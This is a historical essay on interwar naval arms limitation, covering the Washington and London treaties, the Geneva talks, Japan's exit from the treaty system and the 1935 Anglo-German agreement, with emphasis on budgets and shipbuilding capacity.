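The French navy preferred submarines. At Washington, France had asked for 90,000 tons of them and refused to compromise, so the conference set no limit on submarines. France completed 114 between 1922 and 1940, and Italy 115. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes how France and Japan used the uncapped ship classes in the 1920s to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

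### Allowances that nobody used

France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons of new battleships in 1927 and the same again in 1929. The Italian schedule, reproduced on ibiblio, let Italy divide the tonnage among smaller ships. By 1930 neither country had started any of these battleships, so each had 70,000 tons unused, two-fifths of its total battleship cap.

France and Italy also had 60,000 tons each for carriers. Hughes's original formula would have given Italy only about 28,000 tons, but Admiral Acton, its naval delegate at Washington, objected and won more than twice that. Italy built no carriers between the wars.

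These gaps had different causes. Italy could not easily afford new battleships, and its inefficient, protected steel mills charged two and a half to four times the foreign price. France had a much larger national income, but its government had decided as early as 1920 to give new battleships a very low priority. France was limited less by money than by its lack of interest in battleships, which corresponds to a low value v for another battleship in the cost formula.

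Foreign loans could loosen a country's budget limit. In November 1925 the United States settled Italy's war debt at 0.4 percent interest over 62 years, and within four days the Morgan bank lent Mussolini's government $100 million. Other foreign loans worth $195 million followed over the next two years. Sullivan believes this money helps explain why Italian warship building surged from 1925.

The American navy is the clearest example of a budget holding forces down, because Congress limited it more tightly than any treaty the country had signed. The Washington treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, yet Time counted only two American treaty cruisers in mid-1927, both unfinished. Congress was slow to fund the eight it had authorised in 1924, although American yards could easily have built them. The navy also used only about half its carrier allowance, mostly on the two converted battlecruisers.

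### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined, but Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva on 20 June. The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement, although all three governments wanted to save money. Fanning (1994) notes in *Peace and Disarmament* that Coolidge was reducing the national debt and that Japan's budget problems required it to economize. British finances were also strained.

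The American delegation proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio. Britain and the United States would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers and Japan 150,000 to 180,000, according to *Britain, Japan and U.S. Plan Naval Cuts*, a press report from the opening day (Papers Past). Naval Gazing (2019) notes that a limit of around 250,000 tons "conveniently fit" the number of cruisers the Americans planned to buy.

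The British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect trade across the empire. To afford that many, they wanted a small number of treaty cruisers, with the rest limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Simple division shows how far apart the two positions were:

| Size of each cruiser | Ships within 250,000 tons | Ships within 300,000 tons | Tonnage needed for 70 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tons | 25 | 30 | 700,000 |
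| 7,500 tons | 33 | 40 | 525,000 |

Even if every British cruiser had been of the smaller type, the navy would have needed 75 percent more tonnage than the highest American figure. (Many of Britain's existing cruisers were smaller still, so the total would have been lower at first.)

The Americans had no reason to want small cruisers. They had few bases abroad and had agreed in 1922 not to fortify those in the western Pacific, so their ships needed long range. They also distrusted a 6-inch gun limit, because the Washington treaty let governments strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to take guns of that size, and Britain had by far the largest merchant fleet. Papers Past's *American Proposals*, a report from Washington just before the conference, noted that a 6-inch limit would suit merchant ships.

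British planners had the opposite worry, that an American fleet of 25 treaty cruisers could hunt down smaller British ones along the trade routes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) later argued that hunting smaller cruisers was the only excuse for building unarmoured 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. If the Americans built up to their proposed limit in large ships, Britain would have to spend more on large ships too, which would defeat the purpose of the talks.

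Each government was trying to save money by restricting the type of ship it did not want. A common cap high enough for Britain would have forced the Americans either to build far more than Congress had funded or to accept a visibly smaller fleet. A lower cap that suited the Americans would have left Britain with fewer cruisers than it thought it needed. One British minister complained in July that America was threatening to build an equal number for prestige, although its needs were not equal.

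The United States also had much less to offer than in 1921, when Hughes had proposed scrapping 15 ships already under construction. It now had only two treaty cruisers on the way. Britain would have given up real ships in return for restraint that Congress was already imposing. Tight budgets had reduced what countries would have to give up under a treaty, but they had also made one less urgent, because the immediate alternative was not an expensive arms race.

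Japan might have prevented an agreement even if the British and Americans had settled their dispute. On 16 July Japanese and British negotiators provisionally agreed on a 65 percent ratio for Japan in cruisers and destroyers, with 60,000 tons of submarines for each side. The Japanese delegates calculated that this gave Japan 68.7 percent of the larger navies' tonnage overall, just short of the 70 percent in their instructions. Vice-Admiral Kobayashi urged Tokyo to accept, arguing that failure would speed up a naval race and that a better chance was unlikely. The navy vice-minister, Ōsumi Mineo, refused and warned that Japan might ultimately have to "fight to the death." The American naval advisers thought 65 percent too high. The conference collapsed over the British-American cruiser dispute before the delegates had to settle Japan's ratio.

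Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, places the low point in Anglo-American relations just after Geneva and the failed Anglo-French compromise that followed it. In the same period, Congress voted in 1929 for fifteen more cruisers. Britain now faced the possibility that the United States would build the ships after all, which gave the Americans something to trade.

### The London treaty

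*The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that governments concluded from Geneva that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should go back to advising. Herbert Hoover became US president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain that June. MacDonald was willing to accept 50 cruisers instead of 70.

Hoover and MacDonald had settled most of the cruiser dispute before the Wall Street crash, and the London conference opened on 21 January 1930, about twelve weeks after it, so the Great Depression does not easily explain the result. The Depression probably mattered more later in 1930, when governments had to defend the treaty at home and falling revenue made new battleships even less attractive.

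The delegates signed on 22 April. They solved the cruiser problem by splitting the class at a gun size of 6.1 inches and giving each navy more of the type it preferred. Ramold (2022), in *London Naval Treaty*, explains that the Americans wanted a relatively small number of heavily armed ships to work with the battle fleet and the British wanted many lighter ones to patrol the empire, while Japan wanted heavy ships to support its smaller battle line. The caps below, from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied to completed ships at the end of 1936:

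| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15) | 108,400 (12) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The London treaty allowed Britain 339,000 tons of cruisers, only 13 percent more than the highest American figure at Geneva. It also set a rate for exchanging heavy cruisers for light ones, although negotiators in 1927 had been unable to agree on how to compare large and small cruisers. The United States planned to finish 15 heavy cruisers by 1935, and for each of the remaining three of its 18 it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. If it exchanged all three, its total cruiser tonnage would be within two tons of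 Britain's.

If the United States built its last three heavy cruisers, it had to start them one at a time from 1933 and could not finish the third before 1938. As long as it had only 15, Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage would equal 72 percent of the American total.

For battleships, the three main navies extended the building holiday from November 1931 to the end of 1936. They also agreed to scrap or disarm nine more ships, five British, three American and one Japanese. This brought them down to 15, 15 and 9 within about three years. The Washington schedule would have brought them to those numbers only by 1936. France and Italy accepted the holiday too but kept the right to build the battleships they had put off in 1927 and 1929. (Ramold has the two countries declining to sign altogether, but the treaty names them as parties and exempts them only from the limits on smaller ships.)

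Because France and Italy had not accepted those limits, Britain was exposed if either one built heavily. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, allowed any of the three powers to exceed its cap if it judged that new construction by an outside power endangered it. It had to notify the other two of the increase and the reasons, and they could then add a proportionate amount in the same class. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether more British light cruisers would entitle the United States to more heavy ones. The navy secretary, Charles Adams, thought so, but Admiral Pratt and Senator Reed did not, and nobody settled the question.

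The clause made the caps safer to accept but weaker as a guarantee, because each party could decide for itself whether it was in danger, and one government's decision could raise all three limits.

The new caps affected the three countries very differently. The American heavy cruiser cap was well above the existing fleet. According to Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, the United States began building cruisers to close this gap, which relieved some unemployment. If this is right, the treaty raised American construction, contrary to Costlow's view that treaties discourage legislators from funding what they permit. Britain's heavy cruiser cap matched the ships it already had or was building, and the treaty also limited Britain to 91,000 tons of new replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction.

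Japan had the least room to build under the treaty's limits. Its twelve heavy cruisers were already built or under way, so it could add no more while the Americans caught up. Its navy expected to have 78,000 tons of submarines by the end of fiscal 1931 and would have to give up almost a third of that tonnage.

### The fight over ratification in Japan

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to cut spending and cooperate with Britain and the United States. He chose a former finance minister and prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, as chief delegate. Wakatsuki believed Japan could not afford an arms race and thought 65 or 67 percent would be acceptable.

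The navy had set three conditions: 70 percent of American tonnage overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. These came from its war plan, in which submarines and heavy cruisers would wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific so that Japan's battleships could meet it on better terms. Even the navy's supporters of arms limitation shared this view. A 1928 committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura called the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" but considered 70 percent in smaller ships absolutely necessary.

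On 13 March 1930 Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out the compromise that became the treaty. It gave Japan almost exactly the overall ratio it wanted, but not its other two conditions. Katō Kanji, who had wept over the Washington terms and was now chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the compromise to a pie crust without filling. He told Hamaguchi that too few submarines would hamper the capture of the Philippines and patrols as far as Hawaii.

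Katō also explained why he would not accept 60 percent again. Japan's smaller warships already amounted to 74 percent of the American total, he said, and its heavy cruisers to more than 80 percent. The Washington ratio had left Japan in a better position than if it had finished only the ships it had begun, but the same ratio in heavy cruisers would leave it worse off than it already was. Katō was right about this, though his comparison assumed that the United States would keep building slowly, and Congress had just authorised fifteen more ships.

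The financial argument had little effect on naval officers. When a finance ministry official in the delegation raised the cost of a naval arms race, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku shouted that he would smack him in the face if he said another word. The navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, signed a joint telegram recommending the compromise but later urged Tokyo to hold out even if the conference failed. He lacked the authority that Katō Tomosaburō had used to overrule the navy in 1921.

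Hamaguchi told naval leaders on 25 March that he would accept the compromise even if he lost his office or his life over it. Two days later Emperor Hirohito urged him to conclude the treaty quickly, and the final instructions reached London on 1 April.

The decision started a constitutional dispute over the "right of supreme command." The armed forces answered to the emperor and could appeal to him without going through the cabinet. Opponents of the treaty argued that the government could not set the size of the navy against the advice of its general staff. Rear-Admiral Hori, who headed a bureau in the navy ministry, held that force levels were a political matter for the government to decide because they required budget appropriations. The general staff thought it was responsible for judging what Japan's security required.

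Party politics made the quarrel worse. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* places Hamaguchi's Minseitō party among the treaty's supporters and leaders of the rival Seiyūkai among its opponents. In *Letter of YAMANASHI Katsunoshin to SAITO Makoto*, dated 1 May, the vice-minister of the navy asked the governor-general of Korea to support Takarabe as he travelled home, and called the minister's position "extremely difficult and complicated." Tokyo's police chief later told Yamanashi he was lucky to be alive.

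In July the Supreme Military Council formally advised the emperor that the navy opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936. Hamaguchi secured ratification anyway, and the three governments deposited their ratifications in London on 27 October. In November an assassin shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August.

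## 1931 to 1940: Japan leaves the naval treaties

Hamaguchi's policy of thrift and naval restraint ended soon after his death. In the autumn of 1931 Japan's army began to seize Manchuria, and the government was soon borrowing to pay for a larger military. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks on a replacement. Its economy was recovering fast by then, which suggests that Japan stayed in the treaties while it was short of money and left once it could pay for more ships.

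### Manchuria and the end of the gold standard

Hamaguchi had a financial reason to want naval limits. In January 1930 his government returned to the gold standard, which fixed the value of the yen in gold, and it needed foreign lenders to refinance old war bonds that fell due a year later. It borrowed in London and New York that May at 6.2 percent, down from 7 percent in 1924. Shizume (2007), in *Sustainability of Public Debt*, argues that foreign lenders had restrained Japanese budgets since the war with Russia, because Japan could borrow cheaply only if it spent cautiously.

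Two events in September 1931 removed that discipline. On 18 September the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force based in northern China, began a campaign in Manchuria and later widened it without the cabinet's consent. The commander in Korea sent troops to help without permission, and the government later agreed to pay for them. On 21 September Britain left the gold standard. Staying on the standard would no longer guarantee Japan easy access to foreign loans, and Japan left it in December.

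Takahashi Korekiyo became finance minister that month. As prime minister during the Washington conference, he had welcomed the savings it would bring, but he now wanted to spend Japan out of the Depression. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, or JACAR, bonds supplied 34 percent of the government's finances in 1932, up from 2 percent the year before. From November 1932, the Bank of Japan bought the new bonds directly. Historians have usually assumed that Takahashi forced this on the bank, but *Policy Debates on Public Finance* cites archived documents in which the bank seemed confident that it could keep control of the money supply.

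The policy worked well as a stimulus. Until early 1936 the economy grew by an average of 7.2 percent a year after inflation, while prices rose by only about 2 percent.

### Notice and walkout

Meanwhile, the navy was removing the officers who had supported the treaties. Naval officers took part in the murder of Prime Minister Inukai in May 1932. Ōsumi Mineo, who had refused to compromise over the 1927 Geneva conference, became navy minister and dismissed Hori and Yamanashi, two of the main defenders of the London treaty. The navy also forced its former minister, Takarabe, into the reserves. By 1934 few senior officers were left who would argue for a ratio below parity.

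Japanese and American delegates met in London on 24 October 1934 to prepare for the next naval conference. Japan demanded a "common upper limit," a single tonnage cap for all the main navies. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, the American naval attaché in Tokyo had predicted in early September both this demand and Japan's notice to end the treaty.

Japan presented this as disarmament. *Japan to Act*, a press report from December 1934, has Ambassador Saito saying that Japan would discard half its navy if the others accepted a common limit. Adding up the battleship, carrier and smaller-ship caps in the two treaties shows what that would have meant:

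| | Tons allowed under both treaties | Tons under a common limit at half Japan's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,186,200 | 381,525 | 68% |
| Britain | 1,201,700 | 381,525 | 68% |
| Japan | 763,050 | 381,525 | 50% |

Japan's fleet would have gone from 64 percent of the American total to 100 percent, without Japan having to build anything.

On 29 December, Japan's ambassador delivered the notice to end the treaty. The covering message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, says that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none would agree. It also promises that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy. Senior naval officers seem to have hoped that it would expand. When the government decided to end the treaty, they joyfully sent the news by wireless to every squadron and base, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington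 Treaty* (1934).

Japan had followed the treaty's procedure, and the limits stayed in force until 31 December 1936. The *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. A US State Department telegram from the same weeks distinguished this legal step from Japan's conduct in China, which it described as a violation of the nine-power treaty signed at Washington in 1922.

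The full conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. By January 1936 the Japanese Foreign Office still wanted to persuade the other powers, but naval spokesmen wanted to break off the talks early, according to a Tokyo newspaper quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936). The navy prevailed, and the delegation withdrew on 15 January.

*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* records the objections that Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, made that afternoon. He argued that a common upper limit was itself a ratio, with equal shares for every country. He also argued that some countries were easier to defend because of their position, so equal fleets would leave them far stronger near home than they needed to be. Davis offered instead to cut all the fleets in proportion, which would have saved Japan money but kept the ratio that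 its navy wanted to abolish.

### Whether Japan could afford a race

The next table compares military spending with gross national product (GNP), the total value of what the economy produced in a year. The first GNP figure comes from Shizume, and the later rows come from Takeda (2004), *Takahashi's Financial Administration and Economic Recovery*. The 1921 budget share is the newspaper estimate from that year.

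| | Army and navy, share of GNP | Army and navy, share of general budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–21 | 5.7% | about half (1921) |
| 1930 | 3.0% | 28.4% |
| 1934 | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| 1937 | 12.8% | 45.7% |

In 1934 Japan's army and navy took almost exactly the same share of national income as in 1919–21, when Katō Tomosaburō concluded that Japan could not compete with the United States. That share bought more because the economy had grown, but Japan was no closer to matching American resources.

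The jump by 1937 came mostly from the war with China that began that July. The navy's regular budget grew much more slowly, from 488 million yen in 1934–35, according to Time, to 684 million in 1937. Going by Takeda's figures, households, firms and government spent about 17.5 billion yen within Japan in 1934 and 25.1 billion in 1937. The navy's share was therefore about 2.8 percent in 1934 and 2.7 percent in 1937, not counting whatever it received from the special war account.

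The way the government financed its spending had changed much more. In 1919–21 it collected 8.7 percent of GNP in revenue and spent 9.0 percent, not counting payments on its debt. In 1934 it collected 8.3 percent and spent 10.4 percent. The recovery had not raised the share of the economy that the government collected and could spend on ships, so it borrowed the difference.

Shizume tests whether the government was still adjusting its budgets to its debts. His central estimates suggest that for every extra 100 yen of debt, the government improved its yearly balance by 7 yen in 1906–16 and by 2 yen in 1917–31, but let it worsen by 3 yen in 1932–43. He concludes that the debt became unsustainable in about 1932. The last period includes the wars with China and the United States, so the test is weak evidence about the ships that Japan ordered in 1934. Shizume also finds a slight return to caution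 in 1934–36, but it is too small to be statistically significant.

Takahashi estimated that Japanese investors could absorb about 10 billion yen of government bonds and had already taken 8.65 billion, according to Time's *Japan Red Ink Bonds*. He reminded the army and navy ministers that they had promised to think again when the bonds stopped selling. In June 1935 he announced that he would gradually reduce borrowing in the 1936 budget, which brought him into open conflict with the services.

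Takahashi had little power to make the army and navy cut their spending. Cabinets had to be unanimous, so either service minister could bring one down by rejecting the budget. He got some reductions, but not nearly enough to balance the accounts. On 26 February 1936 a group of militarists murdered him, and his successor, Baba Eiichi, let the deficit grow.

The navy also denied that its ships were a burden. Ōsumi told a Diet committee in February 1935 that naval expansion had helped private industry develop, and an accounting admiral warned that cuts might bring economic as well as military devastation. The navy's argument had some merit while men were out of work. Takeda finds that employment did not return to its 1926 level until 1935, so some of the men building warships might otherwise have produced nothing. But steel shipbuilding made up only about 2 percent of manufacturing output in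 the 1930s, so it can hardly have led the recovery.

Economic recovery only partly explains the end of the treaty. Growth and cheap borrowing loosened Japan's budget limit, and the treaty's caps began to bind because the government would now pay for ships that it could not legally build. But when Japan gave notice that it would leave, its finance minister thought borrowing was nearing its limit. The army and navy had gained the power to ignore him, which matters more than how much more the country could afford. Britain's economy was also recovering, yet its government wanted to keep naval limits.

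### Status, China and American willpower

Japanese officials mostly explained their decision in terms of equality. *Japan Withdraws*, a press report of the walkout, quotes a spokesman who blamed the other powers for refusing to concede it. The desire for status is hard to separate from the desire for a bigger fleet, since parity would have provided both. But Davis noted that Japan would allow small adjustments within the common limit for countries with special needs. This suggests that the principle mattered to the Japanese in its own right, and they might have accepted slightly less than full parity in practice.

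The conquest of Manchuria gave the navy another argument for leaving the treaties. It worsened relations with the United States, and the armed services then asked for more money to meet the danger. The ratio had seemed tolerable in 1922, when Japan was promising to respect China's territory, but it looked much riskier now that Japan was seizing some of that territory. If this was the main reason for leaving, Japan would probably have wanted to leave even without an economic recovery.

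*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) suggests why leaving seemed safe. Japan's naval leaders had abandoned the elder Katō's belief that they could not win a building race. They didn't think Japan could match American wealth, but they doubted that American politicians would spend it on a large navy. They were betting that the American budget limit would last, and for several years Congress and the president seemed to prove them right.

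These explanations are compatible, but domestic politics best explains the timing. Many officers had resented the ratio since 1922, when Katō Tomosaburō overruled them. By 1934 no minister had both the wish and the authority to overrule them again.

### New programmes and the *Yamato*

Japan began building up its navy well before it left the treaties. In November 1930, a few weeks after ratification, the cabinet approved the first of three "supplement programmes," for 39 ships. The second, in 1934, added 48 ships and set aside about 432 million yen to build them, with another 33 million for naval aircraft. A third followed in 1937 and brought the total to 153 ships, at a cost of nearly 1.5 billion yen.

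Japan designed the first two programmes to use up its remaining treaty allowances and to add weapons that the treaties did not limit. The first expanded the naval air service to 14 air groups, and the second added eight more. The navy also ordered torpedo boats small enough to escape the destroyer cap. Its designers put too many weapons on small hulls, and in March 1934 one of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm. The navy then had to spend heavily to make other ships more stable, and some of the strength Japan had gained by substituting uncapped weapons for capped ones proved illusory.

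Other ships were easy to convert once the limits ended. Two oilers from the 1934 programme later became aircraft carriers. After the treaties expired, the navy turned the four *Mogami*-class light cruisers, ordered in the first programme, into heavy cruisers by replacing their 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones. The navy had also planned the two *Tone*-class ships as light cruisers, but completed them with 8-inch guns.

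The most ambitious preparation was for a new battleship. In October 1934, the month the London talks began, the Naval General Staff asked for designs with 18-inch guns, although the treaty allowed only 16 inches. Designers worked on the project throughout the two-year notice period, which was legal because the treaty limited only the ships that governments built or acquired. They finished the design in March 1937, and the naval yard at Kure laid down the *Yamato* that November. She displaced about 64,000 tons, almost twice the treaty limit.

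The planners knew that Japan could not build as many battleships as the United States, so they wanted each one to be more powerful. They reasoned that the Americans would keep their battleships narrow enough for the Panama Canal, and therefore smaller. The Japanese ships were expensive. Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN weapons' prices*, a list on an enthusiast's website, gives the cost of one ship as 147.7 million yen. The navy had spent only 176 million yen on all its construction in 1935, though prices had risen by the time it was paying for the *Yamato*.

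### The second London treaty

The other powers kept negotiating after Japan walked out, and the conference closed on 26 March 1936, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Britain, the United States and France had signed a new treaty the day before. Italy, which was under sanctions for invading Ethiopia, did not join until 1938.

The new treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships and required each government to tell the others in advance what it planned to build, but it did not cap the total tonnage of any navy. Japan's departure ended the overall caps for everyone, because the signatories could not safely promise to stop at a fixed total that Japan was free to exceed.

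Battleships could displace up to 35,000 tons, as before, but the maximum gun size fell from 16 inches to 14. The limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the reduction by 1 April 1937. After Japan refused, the United States gave its *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns, while Britain kept 14-inch guns for its *King George V* class because it had already committed to them.

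Like the 1930 treaty, the 1936 treaty had an escalator clause. Japan was concealing its battleship construction and would not tell the signatories how large its new ships were. In June 1938 Britain, France and the United States used the clause to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Within about two years of negotiating the treaty's detailed restrictions, they had relaxed the most important ones, as the treaty allowed.

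### American building and the ratio

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, when the American navy was still well below its treaty caps. That June he put $238 million of public-works money into 32 new warships. Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934, authorising enough construction to reach full treaty strength, although it still had to approve the funding each year. When Britain complained about the shipbuilding, Hull replied that it would create work for some of the country's 12 million unemployed, according to III Publishing's summary of his memoirs. Legislators were now treating the treaty caps as a target to build up to, which is further evidence against Costlow's view.

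While Congress was slow to fund new ships, Japan's actual strength in several classes had stayed well above its treaty share. Building under the 1934 act could reduce Japan to that share without the United States breaking any rule. Japan could stay in the treaties and let its relative strength decline towards 64 percent of the American total, or it could leave and risk an arms race with no upper limit.

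Japan's choice alarmed few people in London or Washington. The U.S. Naval Institute describes American and British leaders as convinced they could win any naval race. The Spectator's *Japan and the Naval Conference* (1936) predicted that the United States would build enough to keep its lead and that the expense would put an alarming strain on Japan's finances. Hector Bywater, a British naval correspondent quoted in *The Withdrawal*, thought Japan's exit had made it inevitable that the Americans would finish their programme, which would give them the world's greatest navy by 1942.

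The prediction took some time to come true. According to Maurer and Maurer, Roosevelt held back at first, hoping to draw Japan into new talks. He changed course in the late 1930s as wars spread in Asia and Europe. In July 1940, a month after France fell, Congress authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships. This was more tonnage than the two treaties had allowed for the entire United States Navy, and about 1.7 times what they had allowed Japan.

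Battleships, where the Washington ratio had applied from the start, provide the clearest comparison:

| | United States | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Washington cap | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 60% |
| New battleships completed, 1941–44 | about 390,000 tons (10 ships) | about 128,000 tons (2 ships) | 33% |

Some of this difference had causes other than the treaty. Germany's victories in Europe were a major reason for the 1940 expansion, and from December 1941 both countries were building for wartime needs. Congress might still have wanted a larger navy by 1940 if Japan had stayed in the treaties. Even so, the figures support Katō Tomosaburō's argument that the cap restrained the United States more than Japan.

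For a few years, Japan gained from leaving. In late 1941 its fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one, the ratio its admirals had wanted since 1921. Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 as new American ships entered service. As Maurer and Maurer point out, Japan's leaders responded by attacking while their fleet was still relatively strong.

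## 1935 to 1939: shipyard capacity and the Anglo-German agreement

In June 1935, six months after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, Adolf Hitler's government agreed to keep the German navy permanently at 35 percent of the British total, a much lower ratio than Japan's. Hitler wanted a larger navy and had no parliament that could refuse him the money. But Germany was starting from a very small fleet, and experts on both sides thought its yards could not reach 35 percent before 1942.

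### The terms

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany six armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, about 108,000 tons in all. It banned German submarines. By April 1935 Germany was openly breaking the ban, and it told the British naval attaché that it had begun building twelve small submarines. The British cabinet had already ruled out a war to stop German rearmament, so it preferred to legalise some of that rearmament in return for a limit.

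Joachim von Ribbentrop, who led the German delegation, opened the talks in London by demanding that Britain accept the 35 percent ratio within days. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, walked out, but the cabinet accepted the ratio the next day. The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June, although the US State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935* records the talks as continuing until 22 June.

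The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) sets out the terms. Germany would never exceed 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth navies, and in principle it would apply the same ratio to each class of ship. Applying it to the British caps then in force under the Washington and London treaties gives the following allowances:

| | British cap (tons) | German allowance at 35% (tons) |
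|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 525,000 | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 51,380 |
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 18,445 |
| Total | 1,201,700 | 420,595 |

The agreement set a separate limit for submarines, allowing Germany up to 45 percent of British submarine tonnage, or about 23,700 tons. Germany could go up to 100 percent if it decided that circumstances required this, after giving Britain notice and discussing the matter. The extra submarines still counted towards the 35 percent limit on total tonnage, so full equality in submarines would have required Germany to give up about 34,000 tons of other ships, roughly one large battleship.

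The allowance could also grow, because once the older treaties expired at the end of 1936, the ratio applied to the ships Britain actually had. Every 100 tons that Britain added allowed Germany another 35. Britain sent Germany forecasts of what British naval strength would be at the end of 1942 and 1943 so that Germany could plan to use its full quota.

### How long Germany would have needed

To go from its full Versailles fleet to 420,595 tons by 1942, Germany would have had to add about 45,000 tons of warships a year, besides replacing old ones. In a joint note in 1938, the Admiralty and the Foreign Office conceded that Germany might reach that total "appreciably earlier" if it tried. They judged that Germany had almost as much naval building capacity as Britain. But they thought it was unlikely to go much beyond 35 percent in the next few years, because it was short of raw materials and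 foreign currency and was giving priority to its army and air force.

In May 1939 Lord Stanhope, the minister responsible for the navy, told the cabinet that Germany was building as fast as it could and could not exceed 35 percent of British tonnage before 1942 or 1943. Four years of construction had not brought the expected date any closer, partly because British rearmament kept raising the tonnage Germany needed to reach 35 percent.

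German shipbuilding history supports these estimates. Peters (2017), in *Deutsche Werften in der Zwischenkriegszeit (1918-1939)*, reports that employment in Germany's seagoing shipyards rose 30 percent, from 64,000 in 1936 to 83,400 about two years later. The yards were still short of skilled workers, as they had been since the mid-1930s, and had trouble getting shipbuilding steel. Merchant ships for German owners fell behind because warships had priority. Germany was by then the world's second-largest shipbuilder, with about a fifth of output, so it had little idle capacity.

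The navy's shortage of steel was partly a matter of choice. Germany produced plenty, but the army and the air force had priority over the navy. The shortage worked more like a budget limit, since Hitler could lift it with an order, which he could not do for the lack of slipways and trained riveters. The German case therefore combines a budget-like limit with a physical one, although the yards would have held the fleet below 35 percent for several years even with plenty of steel.

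### What each government expected to gain

Many British warship builders had failed or shrunk, and Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the navy, doubted that Britain could match every new foreign design. So he wanted rivals to build familiar types of ship in predictable numbers. He particularly wanted Germany to stop building pocket battleships, 10,000-ton ships with 11-inch guns, which fitted neither the battleship nor the cruiser class.

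In a December 1934 study, Captain Edward King, the navy's director of plans, concluded that the most dangerous German fleet would be one made up of pocket battleships, cruisers and submarines for attacking merchant shipping. The easiest to defeat would be a "balanced" fleet, a smaller copy of Britain's own. Applying the 35 percent ratio to each class of ship pushed Germany towards the balanced fleet.

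The main study of this policy is Joseph Maiolo's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998). According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Maiolo argues that Hitler ignored his naval staff's advice, to Britain's advantage. In 1938 Commander Hellmuth Heye, a senior German staff officer, reached much the same view as King. He argued that a balanced German fleet had no realistic chance of beating the British, and he criticised the building priorities that followed from the agreement. But Hitler overruled the officers who wanted a raiding fleet because he thought battleships brought prestige. He might well have built a balanced fleet without any agreement, so it is hard to credit the treaty with much of the British advantage.

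Hitler believed that Germany's naval challenge before 1914 had turned Britain against it, and that giving up the challenge would win British friendship and a free hand in eastern Europe. He called the day of the signing the happiest of his life. These expectations help explain why he offered a permanent limit when he could have asked for a temporary one. He also gave up little for at least seven years by promising not to compete at sea.

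Hitler's admirals were less pleased with the agreement than he was. Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wanted parity with France and thought 35 percent too low. Yet in 1933 he had advised Hitler to aim for a fleet of eight pocket battleships, three carriers, 18 cruisers, 48 destroyers and 74 submarines by 1948. The eight pocket battleships would have come to about 80,000 tons, less than half the agreement's battleship allowance, which suggests that the allowance was well above what the navy had recently been planning.

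### The Z Plan and the denunciation

By 1937 Hitler had begun to think of Britain as a likely enemy, and he gave the navy more money and materials. That December he ordered it to start laying down six battleships with 16-inch guns. In April 1938 Hermann Göring, one of his most powerful ministers, told the British ambassador that Germany would build its fleet up to 100 percent of Britain's if Britain remained hostile. The Admiralty and the Foreign Office called this "clearly bluff" in their joint note, since Germany could catch up only if Britain stopped building for years.

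In December 1938 Germany announced that it would use its right to equality in submarines and build up to its limit in heavy cruisers. The following month Hitler gave the navy first priority for money, labour and materials and approved the Z Plan. One version of the plan called for ten battleships, 16 pocket battleships, eight aircraft carriers and 249 submarines by 1944, while others set a completion date of 1948. Germany's battleship allowance under the 1935 table was enough for only five full-size ships.

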